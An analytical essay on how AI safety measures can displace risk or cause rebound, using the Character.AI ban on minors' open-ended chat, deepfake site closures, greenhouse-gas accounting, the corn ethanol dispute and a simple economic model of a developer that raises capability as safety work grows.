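# Displaced and Rebound Risks in Estimates of What AI Safety Measures Achieve

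## How a safety measure can move risk or bring it back

An AI safety measure is anything a developer, a government or a user does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Most measures act on one system, one company or one group of users, and people then respond. Users switch to rival products, and the developer may release more because its product now looks safer. Economists and risk analysts have studied such responses since the nineteenth century, first in coal use and later in road safety, medicine and pollution control. For AI, the question is how much of the safety gained in one place remains after people respond.

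### A ban on companion chat for minors

Character.AI runs a service on which people talk with AI characters, often as friends or romantic partners. In October 2025, facing several lawsuits, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old, the company announced that it would ban users under 18 from "open-ended" chat, the free-form conversation central to the product. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would first limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then reduce the limit until the chats ended by November 25, and would introduce a new system for working out users' ages. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. The ban covered about 2 million people, since eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* put the share of users under 18 at about 10% of roughly 20 million a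 month. In a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

Some of those teenagers wanted to stop using the chats. In *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, Harrison Dupré collected reactions from Reddit a week after the announcement. One self-described minor, who had tried to quit and failed, wrote, "Having it taken away is for the better." The comment came before the chats ended, so it is evidence only of a wish to stop.

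Others looked for a replacement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives and that small developers advertised there. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said its core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old and said of the people leaving Character.AI, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Many of these apps only ask users to tick a box to confirm their age. One of them, OpenCharacter, let users use AI models that no longer had safety guardrails. The founders of OpenCharacter and another app, Seewa AI, could read users' private chats, although Seewa AI told its users that it encrypted everything.

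These are small operations. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and OpenCharacter, by its founder's account, 100,000. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism does not say how many of them came because of the ban, but even if all of them did, they would be only about a twentieth of the 2 million. Larger uncensored services and general chatbots may have taken far more. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged at the time that some teenagers might go to platforms such as OpenAI's, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

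A year later the company filed for bankruptcy. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) cites legal filings that put the service's monthly users at roughly 12 million, at least 2 million of them children. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, the service lost some 8 million users while the number of children on it barely changed. Children could still use the other features, so their steady numbers don't show that the ban failed. But the ban may have driven away adults, which nobody had intended. One 20-year-old in Harrison Dupré's collection refused to give an ID document to a chatbot site and concluded, "I guess that's the end of C.AI." The lawsuits and better rival products could explain the lost users just as well.

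### The terms

The *direct effect* of a measure is the expected fall in risk if nobody changes their behaviour in response. For Character.AI, it is the harm that open-ended chat on its site would have done to those 2 million minors, assuming they don't switch to another app.

*Displaced risk* is risk that a measure moves to other developers, users, places, times or kinds of harm. For example, if a teenager resumes the same role-play on another app whose age check is a tickbox, the risk has moved to that app.

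*Rebound* is the part of a safety measure's direct effect that is lost because people use the safer system more, or because its developer deploys it sooner or makes it more capable. Suppose a new filter halves the chance that any one chatbot conversation goes wrong. The developer then feels able to offer the chatbot to schools, and the number of conversations rises by half. Expected harm falls to three quarters of its old level. The filter alone would have halved it, so rebound has cancelled half of the reduction.

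Much rebound comes from *risk compensation*, in which people or firms take more risk because something protects them better. For example, a programmer might stop reading AI-written code line by line because an automatic scanner now checks it. Rebound can also happen without risk compensation. A chatbot that stops insulting people will attract more users without any of them having weighed the danger.

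A *spillover benefit* is a fall in risk outside the measure's target, for example when other developers copy a safeguard. Character.AI hoped for one and told Nolan that it wanted to set a "precedent". In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its own AI characters across all its apps (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). Meta might well have done this without Character.AI's example, since it was already under criticism over how its chatbots talked to children, had announced new parental controls some months earlier, and said it wanted to build a special version for teenagers.

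The *net effect* of a measure is the change in total risk, after every response to the measure, compared with what would have happened without it. If a safeguard prevents 100 serious incidents on one service, but 30 of them happen on other services instead and a rival prevents 10 more by copying the safeguard, the net effect is 80 fewer incidents.

A safety measure *backfires* when displacement and rebound exceed its direct effect, so that total risk rises. This is more likely when people move to something more harmful. If an hour of chat on the replacement apps does four times as much harm as an hour on Character.AI, the ban backfires once more than a quarter of the lost hours move there. If the replacements are no more harmful than Character.AI, moving all the lost hours there would at most cancel the gain, provided the teenagers chat no longer than before.

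### Three routes

Character.AI sells one kind of product. More is at stake with *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A *safeguard* is any control that a developer builds into a model or puts around it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, checking users' ages, limiting who may use it, or guarding it against theft. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot recall them, and users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

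**Risk can shift to less careful developers.** When a measure makes one developer's product stricter, slower or more expensive, users can move to another's. Users of AI companions were doing this well before the Character.AI ban. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of 3,292 Reddit posts about romance with AI from 2017 to August 2025, found that some users who resented tighter filters recommended platforms with looser ones. Several had left a platform but still used AI companions.

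*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measures a similar movement. MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images of real people, closed in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill that made publishing such images a federal crime. Afterward, activity around such images on three other forums stayed at or above the level the researchers projected from other pornographic sections of the same sites. On one of the three, activity had begun rising before either event, so the closure and the bill cannot explain all of the increase. Similarly, when a frontier developer turns down a contract or holds back a model, the activity it meant to prevent may move to rival laboratories.

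**A safeguard can bring deployment forward or widen it.** Here the developer that adopts the measure is also the one that responds to it. Suppose a laboratory has a model that it considers too dangerous to sell because it could help someone make a pathogen. Its engineers build a filter that catches most such requests, and the laboratory releases the model. The filter's effect depends on what the laboratory would have done without it. If it would have released the model anyway, the filter is simply a gain, and a large one. But if it would have withheld the model, the filter made possible whatever misuse still gets through, along with the model's benefits.

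**One open-weight release can loosen the standard for the next.** Developers often defend such a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. Once the model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for later releases. A careful developer may test a model, find that it adds little risk and publish it in good faith, but the new baseline then makes a somewhat more dangerous model look like a small step too. Over several releases, the total risk can rise a lot without anyone having to justify the whole increase.

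Sharing a model publicly is also hard to reverse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on CivitAI, a site where people share image-generating models and their add-ons, and found that the site had flagged 33,804 as made to reproduce a real person's likeness. CivitAI later banned deepfakes of real people. Investigations suggest that users then moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another hosting site. The ban also could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

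### From coal to countervailing risks

The idea of rebound goes back to *The Coal Question* (1865), by the English economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal run out sooner, because efficiency makes each unit of work cheaper and people then want more of it. Many of his contemporaries hoped efficiency would make the coal last longer. Scottish ironworks had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron to less than a third, and between 1830 and 1863 their total consumption rose tenfold. Railways were spreading in the same decades, so the growth in demand can't all be due to efficiency. Energy economists of the late twentieth century named the effect rebound, and called it backfire when total consumption goes up.

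In the case of AI, expected harm plays the role of coal. A safeguard reduces the harm expected from each use, which weakens one reason to limit use. The analogy is imperfect because an ironmaster paid for every ton of coal, while much of the harm from an AI system falls on people other than its developer. Rebound can occur only if the risk was holding back a developer or user, whether through conscience, lawsuits, regulators or fear for their reputation.

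In 1975, Sam Peltzman applied the argument to safety. He claimed that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and researchers have disputed this claim ever since.

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) extended the analysis from behaviour to side effects of every kind. Tumney's review, also titled *Risk versus risk*, lists the book's nine case studies, which include oestrogen therapy, elderly drivers, pesticides and lead recycling. Graham and Wiener call the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger that it creates or increases a countervailing risk. They classify countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

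| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Risk offset*: a teenager loses one companion app and meets similar characters on another | *Risk transfer*: large companies use AI to repair their software, and attackers turn to small firms |
| **Different kind of harm** | *Risk substitution*: the teenager is safe from the chatbot's bad advice but grieves for a lost companion | *Risk transformation*: moderators read disturbing chats in order to protect the users |

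Of the four, substitution has the most evidence from companion apps. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 occasions when a platform altered or ended users' relationships with an AI companion, and tracked the language of the matching Reddit communities before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. For several of these measures, the rise was larger where the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship. However, the sample leans towards painful cases, because changes that didn't cut off access completely were included only if a negative reaction was documented. Posts also show what a community expresses, which is not a direct measure of how ill its members are. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) call the Character.AI ban much needed and also report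 that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Both can be true, so an estimate of the ban's net effect has to include any benefits as well as the distress it caused.

The example of transformation is real too. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they review flagged content themselves, so they have to read "all kinds of crazy stuff".

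Graham and Wiener's types describe where a countervailing risk falls but not how large it is, and they leave out spillover benefits. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts who look for a regulation's harmful side effects and ignore its helpful ones will judge regulation too harshly.

### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

The economist Albert Hirschman was suspicious more generally of arguments against reform. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) examines two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, the widening of the vote and the welfare state, and identifies three that recur. The perversity argument is that a reform will bring about the opposite of its aim, the futility argument is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something already won. Perversity is another name for backfire, and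 futility corresponds to displacement and rebound that cancel the whole direct effect. Opponents of English poor relief warned that it would create more poverty, and opponents of American welfare programmes said much the same well over a century later.

Hirschman accepted that some reforms backfire. But opponents predict this of nearly every reform, so a listener learns very little about a particular reform from hearing the prediction.

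Critics now also argue that some chatbot rules would do nothing (futility) or make things worse (perversity). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a Washington technology think tank, warns that some approaches "would be ineffective or counterproductive". Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards over age verification and blanket bans, and may be right about some of these. Such arguments have met suspicion before. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, recalls that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the Clinton years removed risk from the agency's list of guiding principles, reportedly at the urging of environmental groups, which saw risk analysis as an obstacle to regulation.

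Even writers who take risk shifting seriously have not claimed that it usually happens. In *Redistributing Risk*, a decade before Graham and Wiener, Whipple warned that banning one hazard can push people towards a worse one. But Whipple also thought that many and probably most safety measures work without any conspicuous shift in risk, and that nobody knew how common the bad cases were.

A claim that a measure backfired therefore needs estimates of how much of the risky activity moved and how much more dangerous it is in its new place. The interviews with app developers make it very likely that some teenagers ended up somewhere worse after the Character.AI ban, but they provide neither estimate. A claim that the ban delivered its full direct effect would need the same two estimates.

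## How to calculate a net effect

Greenhouse gas (GHG) accountants already have a method for estimating a decision's effects outside the organisation that makes it. *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of* (Brander, 2021) explains it with a case from Scotch whisky. Distilling leaves grain residues, which farmers used to feed to their livestock. When distillers started burning the residues in place of fossil fuels, their reported emissions fell. But the farmers then had to buy more soy meal, and growing more soy contributes to deforestation abroad, which the distillers' figures don't include.

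### Inventories and effects

Those figures are an inventory produced by *allocational accounting* (Brander used the older term, "attributional"), which assigns emissions to whoever is responsible for them under a fixed rule. *Consequential accounting* counts every change in emissions that a decision causes, wherever it occurs. Brander notes that the distinction applies to all social and environmental accounting, and it carries over easily to AI.

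A risk report in which an AI company estimates the harm from its own models is an inventory. After Character.AI's ban, such a report could have shown harm from open-ended chats with minors falling almost to zero, because it would have left out a teenager who had moved to another app with a tickbox age check. Extending the report to the company's suppliers and business customers would still leave that teenager out. According to Brander, distillers have the same problem, as their inventories go down while total emissions go up, even when supply-chain emissions are included. Gillenwater (2025), in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*, adds that a very wide inventory wastes work on many sources that the decision never affected.

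The effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the same year without it. An inventory instead compares one year with an earlier one. Suppose a developer counts 100 serious incidents involving its models one year, adds a filter, and counts 70 the next. If growing use would otherwise have pushed the number to 150, the filter prevented 80 incidents, not the 30 found by comparing the two years. If use was falling and the number would have dropped to 60 without the filter, the filter caused a net increase of 10.

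Inventories are still useful. If every developer counted harms under the same rule, anyone could add up the results and compare the total with a limit, as governments do with national emissions. In *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*, Brander, Burritt and Christ (2019) also defend inventories because a company judged only by consequences would have to answer for an impossibly long list of things it could have done and didn't. They would use an inventory to settle what a company is responsible for, and consequential accounting to choose between actions. For AI, this would keep a developer answerable for its own model even if a rival would have released a similar one.

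Mixing the two methods makes the results of both unreliable. Brander recalls that companies following British government guidance once entered a negative figure for recycled waste, because recycling avoids landfill emissions. As a result, their inventories no longer matched actual emissions. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it subtracted the harm it believed it had prevented at rivals from the harm its own models did.

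In the whisky example, the amount of Scotch by-products going into British animal feed did fall, by an estimated 57% between 2012 and 2019, according to *Distillery by-products, livestock feed and bio-energy use*, from the Scottish agricultural college SRUC. Whisky output also dipped in those years, but by much less. It is less clear whether total emissions rose. ClimateXChange's *Whisky by-products in renewable energy* (2017) found a negligible difference between burning the residues and feeding them to animals, and a clear advantage for burning where it replaced heavy fuel oil. *Effects of alternative uses of distillery by-products* found the biggest savings where the residues replaced soya meal, and *Circular use of feed by-products from alcohol production* also favoured feed. When a reader suggested that the residues might otherwise have been left to rot, Brander agreed that burning them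 would then prevent methane emissions. The distiller's own inventory could look equally good in all of these cases.

### From the measure to the marginal supplier

An estimate needs a precise description of the measure. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors and at the same time introduced a new way of determining every user's age. The age checks drove away adults who refused to show an ID, so the chat ban alone would have had a different net effect.

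The next step is to set the counterfactual baseline. A court or a regulator might later have forced Character.AI to adopt a similar ban. If that would have taken six months, the company's decision changed only six months of chats. An analyst who assumes that the chats would otherwise have continued for years will greatly overestimate both the ban's benefit and the displacement it caused.

Gillenwater's rule is that the accounting boundary should include all the sources that the decision changes, and only those. For the companion ban, the boundary includes teenagers, adults, rival apps and companies such as Meta that might copy the policy. A bank that uses a language model to write software can be left out, however risky its software is.

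Finding out where people go is usually the hardest part, and the average alternative is the wrong place to look. Brander and colleagues show this with a market in which four suppliers together make 45 units of a product:

| Supplier | Units made | Emissions per unit (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 7.5 | 75 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 100 |

A, B and C are working at full capacity. A customer who buys from A because it is the cleanest takes a unit that somebody else would have bought. That person has to buy elsewhere, so D makes one more unit. The purchase adds 10 kg of emissions, not A's 5 kg. D is the *marginal supplier*, the one whose output changes when demand shifts. The effects of individual purchases also don't add up to total emissions. At 10 kg each, 45 purchases would come to 450 kg, but the four suppliers emit only 315 kg.

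A shortage of computing power could produce the same pattern in AI. If a careful developer is already selling all its capacity, a customer who chooses it for its safety record pushes another customer towards a rival with spare capacity. This doesn't happen if the careful developer can rent more servers.

Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, describes a five-question procedure for identifying the marginal supplier:

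1. Does the short term or the long term matter?
2. Which market does the change affect?
3. Is demand in that market growing or shrinking?
4. Which suppliers can change their output?
5. Which of them will? In a growing market it is the one that can expand most cheaply, and in a fast-shrinking one it is the one that costs most to keep running.

For teenagers leaving Character.AI, the market is romantic and role-play chat that is open to minors. If demand there is growing, the procedure points to apps that barely check anyone's age, because they can take on teenagers at almost no cost. Ekvall warns that the procedure is only "a structured way to arrive at an assumption", and one of its weaknesses is that it selects only one destination, when teenagers probably move to several. Suppose that 80% of those who switch go to a mainstream chatbot that is half as harmful as Character.AI, and 20% go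 to an app that is four times as harmful. On average, their new chats are 1.2 times as harmful as the old ones (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4). An analyst who looked only at the most popular destination would miss two thirds of that harm, which comes from the 20%.

The time span matters because suppliers respond slowly. Ekvall explains that extra demand for electricity makes existing power stations run harder in the short term, while in the long term it affects which stations get built or closed. The lighting in one house is very unlikely to decide whether a power station gets built, but the effect would be enormous if it did. Multiplying the small chance by the large effect gives about one extra unit of capacity for each unit of demand. The same reasoning applies to a customer who leaves one AI laboratory for another. A single contract rarely decides whether the second laboratory trains a bigger model,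 but counting its influence as zero is a mistake.

There is also no natural point at which to stop counting indirect effects. In the models Ekvall discusses, they never end because power stations eventually need replacing, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

### Three worked examples

When harms are many and separate, total risk is a sum over all providers:

Total risk = (use of A × risk per use of A) + (use of B × risk per use of B) + …

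**Displacement.** A restriction removes 40 units of use from a provider whose risk per unit is 1. Half of that use stops altogether, and the other half moves to a provider that is three times as risky. Risk falls by 40 at the first provider and rises by 20 × 3 = 60 at the second, so the total goes up by 20. In general, if a share *s* of the removed use moves and is *k* times as risky where it ends up, then

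Change in total risk = −direct effect × (1 − *s* × *k*)

The measure backfires when *s* × *k* is greater than 1, and here it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Criminologists do a related calculation with crime counts, called the weighted displacement quotient.

The formula assumes that the people who move are typical users and that they use the new service as much as the old one. These assumptions may not hold, because the users who take the trouble to find an unfiltered app may be the ones whose chats were already the most dangerous, and they may chat for longer there.

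**Rebound.** If a safeguard halves the risk per use from 1 to 0.5 and use rises from 100 to 160, total risk falls from 100 to 80. Without the extra use, it would have fallen to 50. The extra use cancels 30 of the expected 50 units of improvement, so rebound is 60%.

This safeguard would have backfired only if use had more than doubled. Weaker safeguards backfire with less growth. If a safeguard lowers the risk per use by 10%, it backfires once use grows by more than about 11%, whereas one that removes 90% of the risk does so only when use exceeds ten times its original level. Developers can therefore undo small improvements quite easily by launching in a few more countries.

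But only growth in use that the safeguard causes counts as rebound. Suppose use would have reached 130 anyway. Total risk without the safeguard would then have been 130, and the safeguard alone would have cut it to 65. The observed total is still 80, so rebound is 15 out of 65, or 23%. Changing only the baseline cuts the estimated rebound by more than half.

**A catastrophe that either of two developers could cause.** A sum works for harms that can happen over and over, but a catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once. If developer A has a 2% chance of causing one and developer B has a 5% chance, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them does is

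1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.90%

Now A adopts a safety measure that halves its own risk to 1%, and B responds in a way that raises B's risk to 6%. The total becomes

1 − (0.99 × 0.94) = 6.94%

A's inventory shows that its risk has halved, but the chance that at least one developer fails has risen very slightly. The two individual risks add up to 7% both before and after the change, but this sum double-counts the chance that both developers fail, which is smaller after the change. For the overall risk not to increase, B's risk could have risen by no more than about 0.96 of a percentage point.

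Independence is a strong assumption, since developers copy each other's methods and might fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, A would cause a catastrophe only in circumstances where B would too. The total risk would then equal B's risk, so A's measure would not reduce it, and B's response would raise it from 5% to 6%.

### Side benefits

All three examples leave out any benefits a measure has elsewhere. In the example where the restriction raised total risk by 20, suppose the riskier provider already had 100 units of use and now has 120. If it responds to the restriction by copying one safeguard that makes each use 10% safer, its risk per unit falls from 3 to 2.7. Its total risk is then 324, up 24 from the original 300. The first provider's risk is still down by 40, so the restriction now lowers total risk by 16. The small improvement outweighs the displacement because it applies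 to all 120 units of use, and only 20 of those were displaced.

*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, by Rascoff and Revesz, objects to leaving out side benefits. When it was written, judges, academics and members of Congress were increasingly calling on agencies to examine the new risks that regulation creates, and *Risk versus Risk* was the most thorough guide. Hardly anyone was calling for an equal search for side benefits, even though examples were easy to find. Tighter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also prevented many deaths from accidents and suicides involving exhaust fumes. Policies against greenhouse gases are also likely to reduce ordinary air pollution. Rascoff and Revesz see no convincing reason to think that side benefits are rarer than side harms.

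Rascoff and Revesz also blamed institutions. Regulatory agencies tended to ignore side effects, both harmful and beneficial. The White House office that reviews regulations, which many saw as hostile to regulation, then paid more attention to the harms. John Graham, co-editor of *Risk versus Risk*, took charge of that office in 2001. They wanted agencies to count both kinds of side effect from the start.

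The opposite bias is just as plausible in AI. A company assessing its own safeguard has a strong incentive to expect that others will copy it, and little incentive to look for the users who left. Counting benefits and harms equally would also correct this bias, but only if assessors require as much evidence for a possible benefit as for a possible harm.

### The corn ethanol dispute

The most public test of consequential accounting involved biofuels. Burning corn ethanol releases carbon dioxide that the corn absorbed while it grew, and most studies before 2008 found that replacing petrol with ethanol modestly reduced emissions. In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (2008), Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues asked what would happen to the food the land had been producing.

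One study used a model of world agriculture to simulate an extra 56 billion litres of American corn ethanol a year, which would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol can replace about a third of the lost animal feed, but corn prices still rise by 40% and American corn exports fall by 62%. Farmers in other countries make up most of the difference, and they generally need more land per ton because their yields are lower. Farmers around the world bring another 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil.

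Each converted hectare releases 351 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, for a total of roughly 3.8 billion tons. Each hectare of corn used for ethanol saves 1.8 tons a year, or about 23 million tons a year in total. Dividing total emissions by annual savings shows that it would take about 165 years to offset the land-use emissions, close to the published figure of 167. Spread over 30 years, those emissions add 104 grams per megajoule of fuel. Petrol emits 92 grams per megajoule, and corn ethanol emits 74 without land use. Including land use therefore changes the estimate for ethanol from a 20% saving relative to petrol to a 93% increase.

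Whether ethanol raises or lowers net emissions depends on the time span. It achieves a net reduction after 167 years, but Searchinger and colleagues chose a 30-year period because they thought emissions cuts in that period were especially important. Even under much more favorable assumptions about yields, land and technology, they found that ethanol would need 34 years to break even.

They also argued that a rule against growing biofuels on freshly cleared forest would have little effect, because fuel companies would buy from existing farmland and other farmers would clear forest to replace the food. A rule that bans a dangerous AI activity only at approved suppliers could fail in the same way. They found, too, that some of the missing food would never be replaced, partly because people in developing countries would eat worse, which reduces emissions in a way nobody would want. Likewise,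 a teenager who doesn't switch to another app may be better off or may just be lonely, and we can't tell which by counting displaced users.

Searchinger and colleagues put emissions at 92 grams per megajoule for petrol and 74 for ethanol before land-use change, so ethanol is better only if land-use change adds less than 18 grams. *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a brief from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports that later estimates from GTAP, an influential economic model, fell from 27 grams in 2010 to 12 by 2017. With Searchinger and colleagues' other figures unchanged, ethanol is worse than petrol on the 2010 estimate but better on the 2017 one.

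Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how people respond. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that higher crop prices would not raise average yields. In GTAP, a 1% rise in prices raised yields by 0.25%, so farmers needed less new land. In later versions, farmers could also plough up old pasture, which holds less carbon than forest, and grow more than one crop a year on the same field. Critics disputed these changes, and some complained that most of the model's thousands of parameters had no empirical support.

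Other researchers tried to measure the uncertainty. Dumortier (2009) varied the assumptions about yields and land and found that the payback period ranged from 31 to 180 years. Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2010) put the outer bounds for land-use emissions at 10 and 340 grams per megajoule, and their broadest 95% interval ran from 21 to 142. That interval is wide, but all of it lies above 18 grams, so it would have supported a confident case against corn ethanol. The lower GTAP estimate later fell outside the interval. When EPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency, ran five models on the same scenarios in 2023, one produced a slight fall in land-use emissions from corn ethanol.

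Some experts reject these calculations altogether. In a fact sheet from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Kline and Efroymson (2021) say that the idea that ethanol pushes farming onto new land elsewhere lacks empirical support and that no one can verify the simulations. Resources for the Future, however, reports broad agreement that the effect exists. It cites a 2025 study that inferred from land records that demand for biofuel accounted for about a fifth of the forest that Indonesia and Malaysia converted to oil palm between 2002 and 2018. This is good evidence that displacement happens, but it concerns vegetable oil, so it can't establish the size of the effect for corn ethanol.

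### Whether anyone can check the estimate

Even after a measure has been taken, the analyst can observe only what happened and has to predict what would have happened without it. Ekvall, who has worked on such assessments for three decades, concludes that the actual effects of a small change in electricity demand "are and will remain basically unknown".

This problem was central to a dispute in 2014. Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig had argued that inventories of a product's emissions mislead policymakers who want to know how much a policy will help the climate. Dale and Kim (2014) replied in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested* that they doubted economic models could predict how markets would respond. Other researchers pointed out that inventories were still useful for labelling products and enforcing regulations.

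Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig accepted much of this. Their 2014 paper, *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”*, said they did not oppose every use of inventories. According to Brander and colleagues, they also accepted that consequential estimates may be very uncertain, but held that a decision-maker needs to know about the uncertainty. If one option does well in every plausible scenario and another only in some, that is a reason to prefer the first. *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling* (Weidema, 2016) went further and denied that consequential models have to be more uncertain.

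Plevin and colleagues make the stronger case about what to calculate. The difficulty of estimating an effect doesn't justify substituting an inventory for the estimate. But their critics raise a fair concern about trust. Ekvall notes that a method is easier to abuse when its results depend heavily on the analyst's choices, and consequential accounting involves many such choices. In AI, the analyst will often work for the company whose safeguard is under review. Publishing the baseline and the expected destinations of users before the measure takes effect would at least stop the company from choosing them to fit the result.

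A comparison group can sometimes stand in for the missing baseline, as when the deepfake researchers projected activity from other sections of the same forums. A developer could similarly introduce a safeguard in some countries before others and compare them. This works less well when users, rivals or downloaded models move between the countries.

Governments have handled the uncertainty about ethanol's land-use emissions in different ways. California includes an estimate of them in each fuel's score. The European Union decided that the estimates were too uncertain to use this way, so it capped fuels made from food crops. In July 2025 the US Congress told the Treasury to leave these emissions out when it calculates a tax credit for clean fuels, which in practice sets them at zero. Zero is the hardest of the three approaches to defend, since almost everyone agrees that the effect exists. A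 cap limits the damage without requiring an exact number.

Reporting a range and the chance of backfire is more honest than reporting a single figure. For the earlier restriction with a direct effect of 40, suppose an analyst knows only that 10% to 50% of the lost use will move elsewhere and that it will be one to four times as risky there. If every value in those ranges is equally likely and the two quantities are independent, total risk falls by 10 on average. The result could be anything from a fall of 36 to a rise of 40, and the chance that the restriction backfires is about 26%.

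The same calculation shows that it is most useful to find out how risky the rival services are. If a test showed that they were at most twice as risky, the restriction could not increase the total risk. At most half the users might move, and the risk they added elsewhere would at most cancel the gain, so the analyst would not need to track how many actually moved.

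## Models of a single developer that responds to safer technology

The worked examples above assumed how much use would grow after a safeguard. A formal model can derive the response from what the developer wants. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a very simple model in which a single AI developer decides how far to push its technology after others have made it safer. The model leaves out rival developers, although Trammell suspects that competition makes the response stronger.

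### A developer that picks its own risk

First, people outside the developer do some amount of safety work, *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is or how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and

Probability of survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Survival is certain if C is zero and becomes less likely as C grows. Safety work slows that decline.

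To the developer, a catastrophe is worth 0 and survival is worth C + k. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, and k is the value the developer places on life without the system. The developer therefore maximises

Expected value = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/S. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which gives

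C = S − k

If S is below k, any capability leaves the developer worse off, so it chooses none. Otherwise the probability of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)), and the effect of safety work depends on k.

If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. The probability of survival is then 1/e, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does, because the developer responds to each improvement by taking enough extra risk to cancel it. If k is negative, the developer considers life without AI even worse than the catastrophe and takes enormous risks from the start. Safety work helps in this case. With k = −1, survival rises from 14% at S = 1 to 29% at S = 4. Most people would rather live without AI than die from it, so k is realistically positive, and safety work then lowers the chance of survival. The table shows this for k = 1, first with no limit on useful capability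 and then with a ceiling of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

If S rose from 2 to 4 and the developer kept its capability at 1, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78, so the direct effect is a fall in risk of 17 percentage points. But the developer responds by raising its capability to 3, which adds 31 points of risk. The net effect is a 13-point increase in risk (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

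Trammell explains the result with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot-farming technology, carrots get cheaper, so the shopper buys more of them and may well buy fewer potatoes. An AI developer chooses between capability and survival in the same way, and safety work in this model acts as a subsidy for capability. When S doubles, the developer can have twice the capability at the same probability of survival, as if the price of carrots had halved. With k = 0, it doubles its capability and survival stays the same. With k = 1, it triples its capability, because C + k has to double from 2 to 4, which takes C from 1 to 3.

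The result does not depend on the exponential curve. A reader pointed out that some uses of AI pose no existential danger, so the probability of survival should stay near 1 at low levels of capability. Trammell tried a curve that starts flat, 1 − C²/S, with k = 0. Survival was again equally likely at every level of safety work, this time with probability two thirds.

### The ceiling and the valley

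It matters much more whether the developer can keep benefiting from greater capability without limit. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic, since at any given time a bigger or more widely deployed system will eventually cost more than it earns. With a ceiling of 3 on capability, the developer reaches the ceiling at S = 4. Further safety work then no longer leads it to increase capability, so survival begins to rise. The relationship between safety work and survival is therefore U-shaped, but the recovery is slow. Survival returns to 0.9 only when S is about 28, and reaches 0.99 when S is almost 300.

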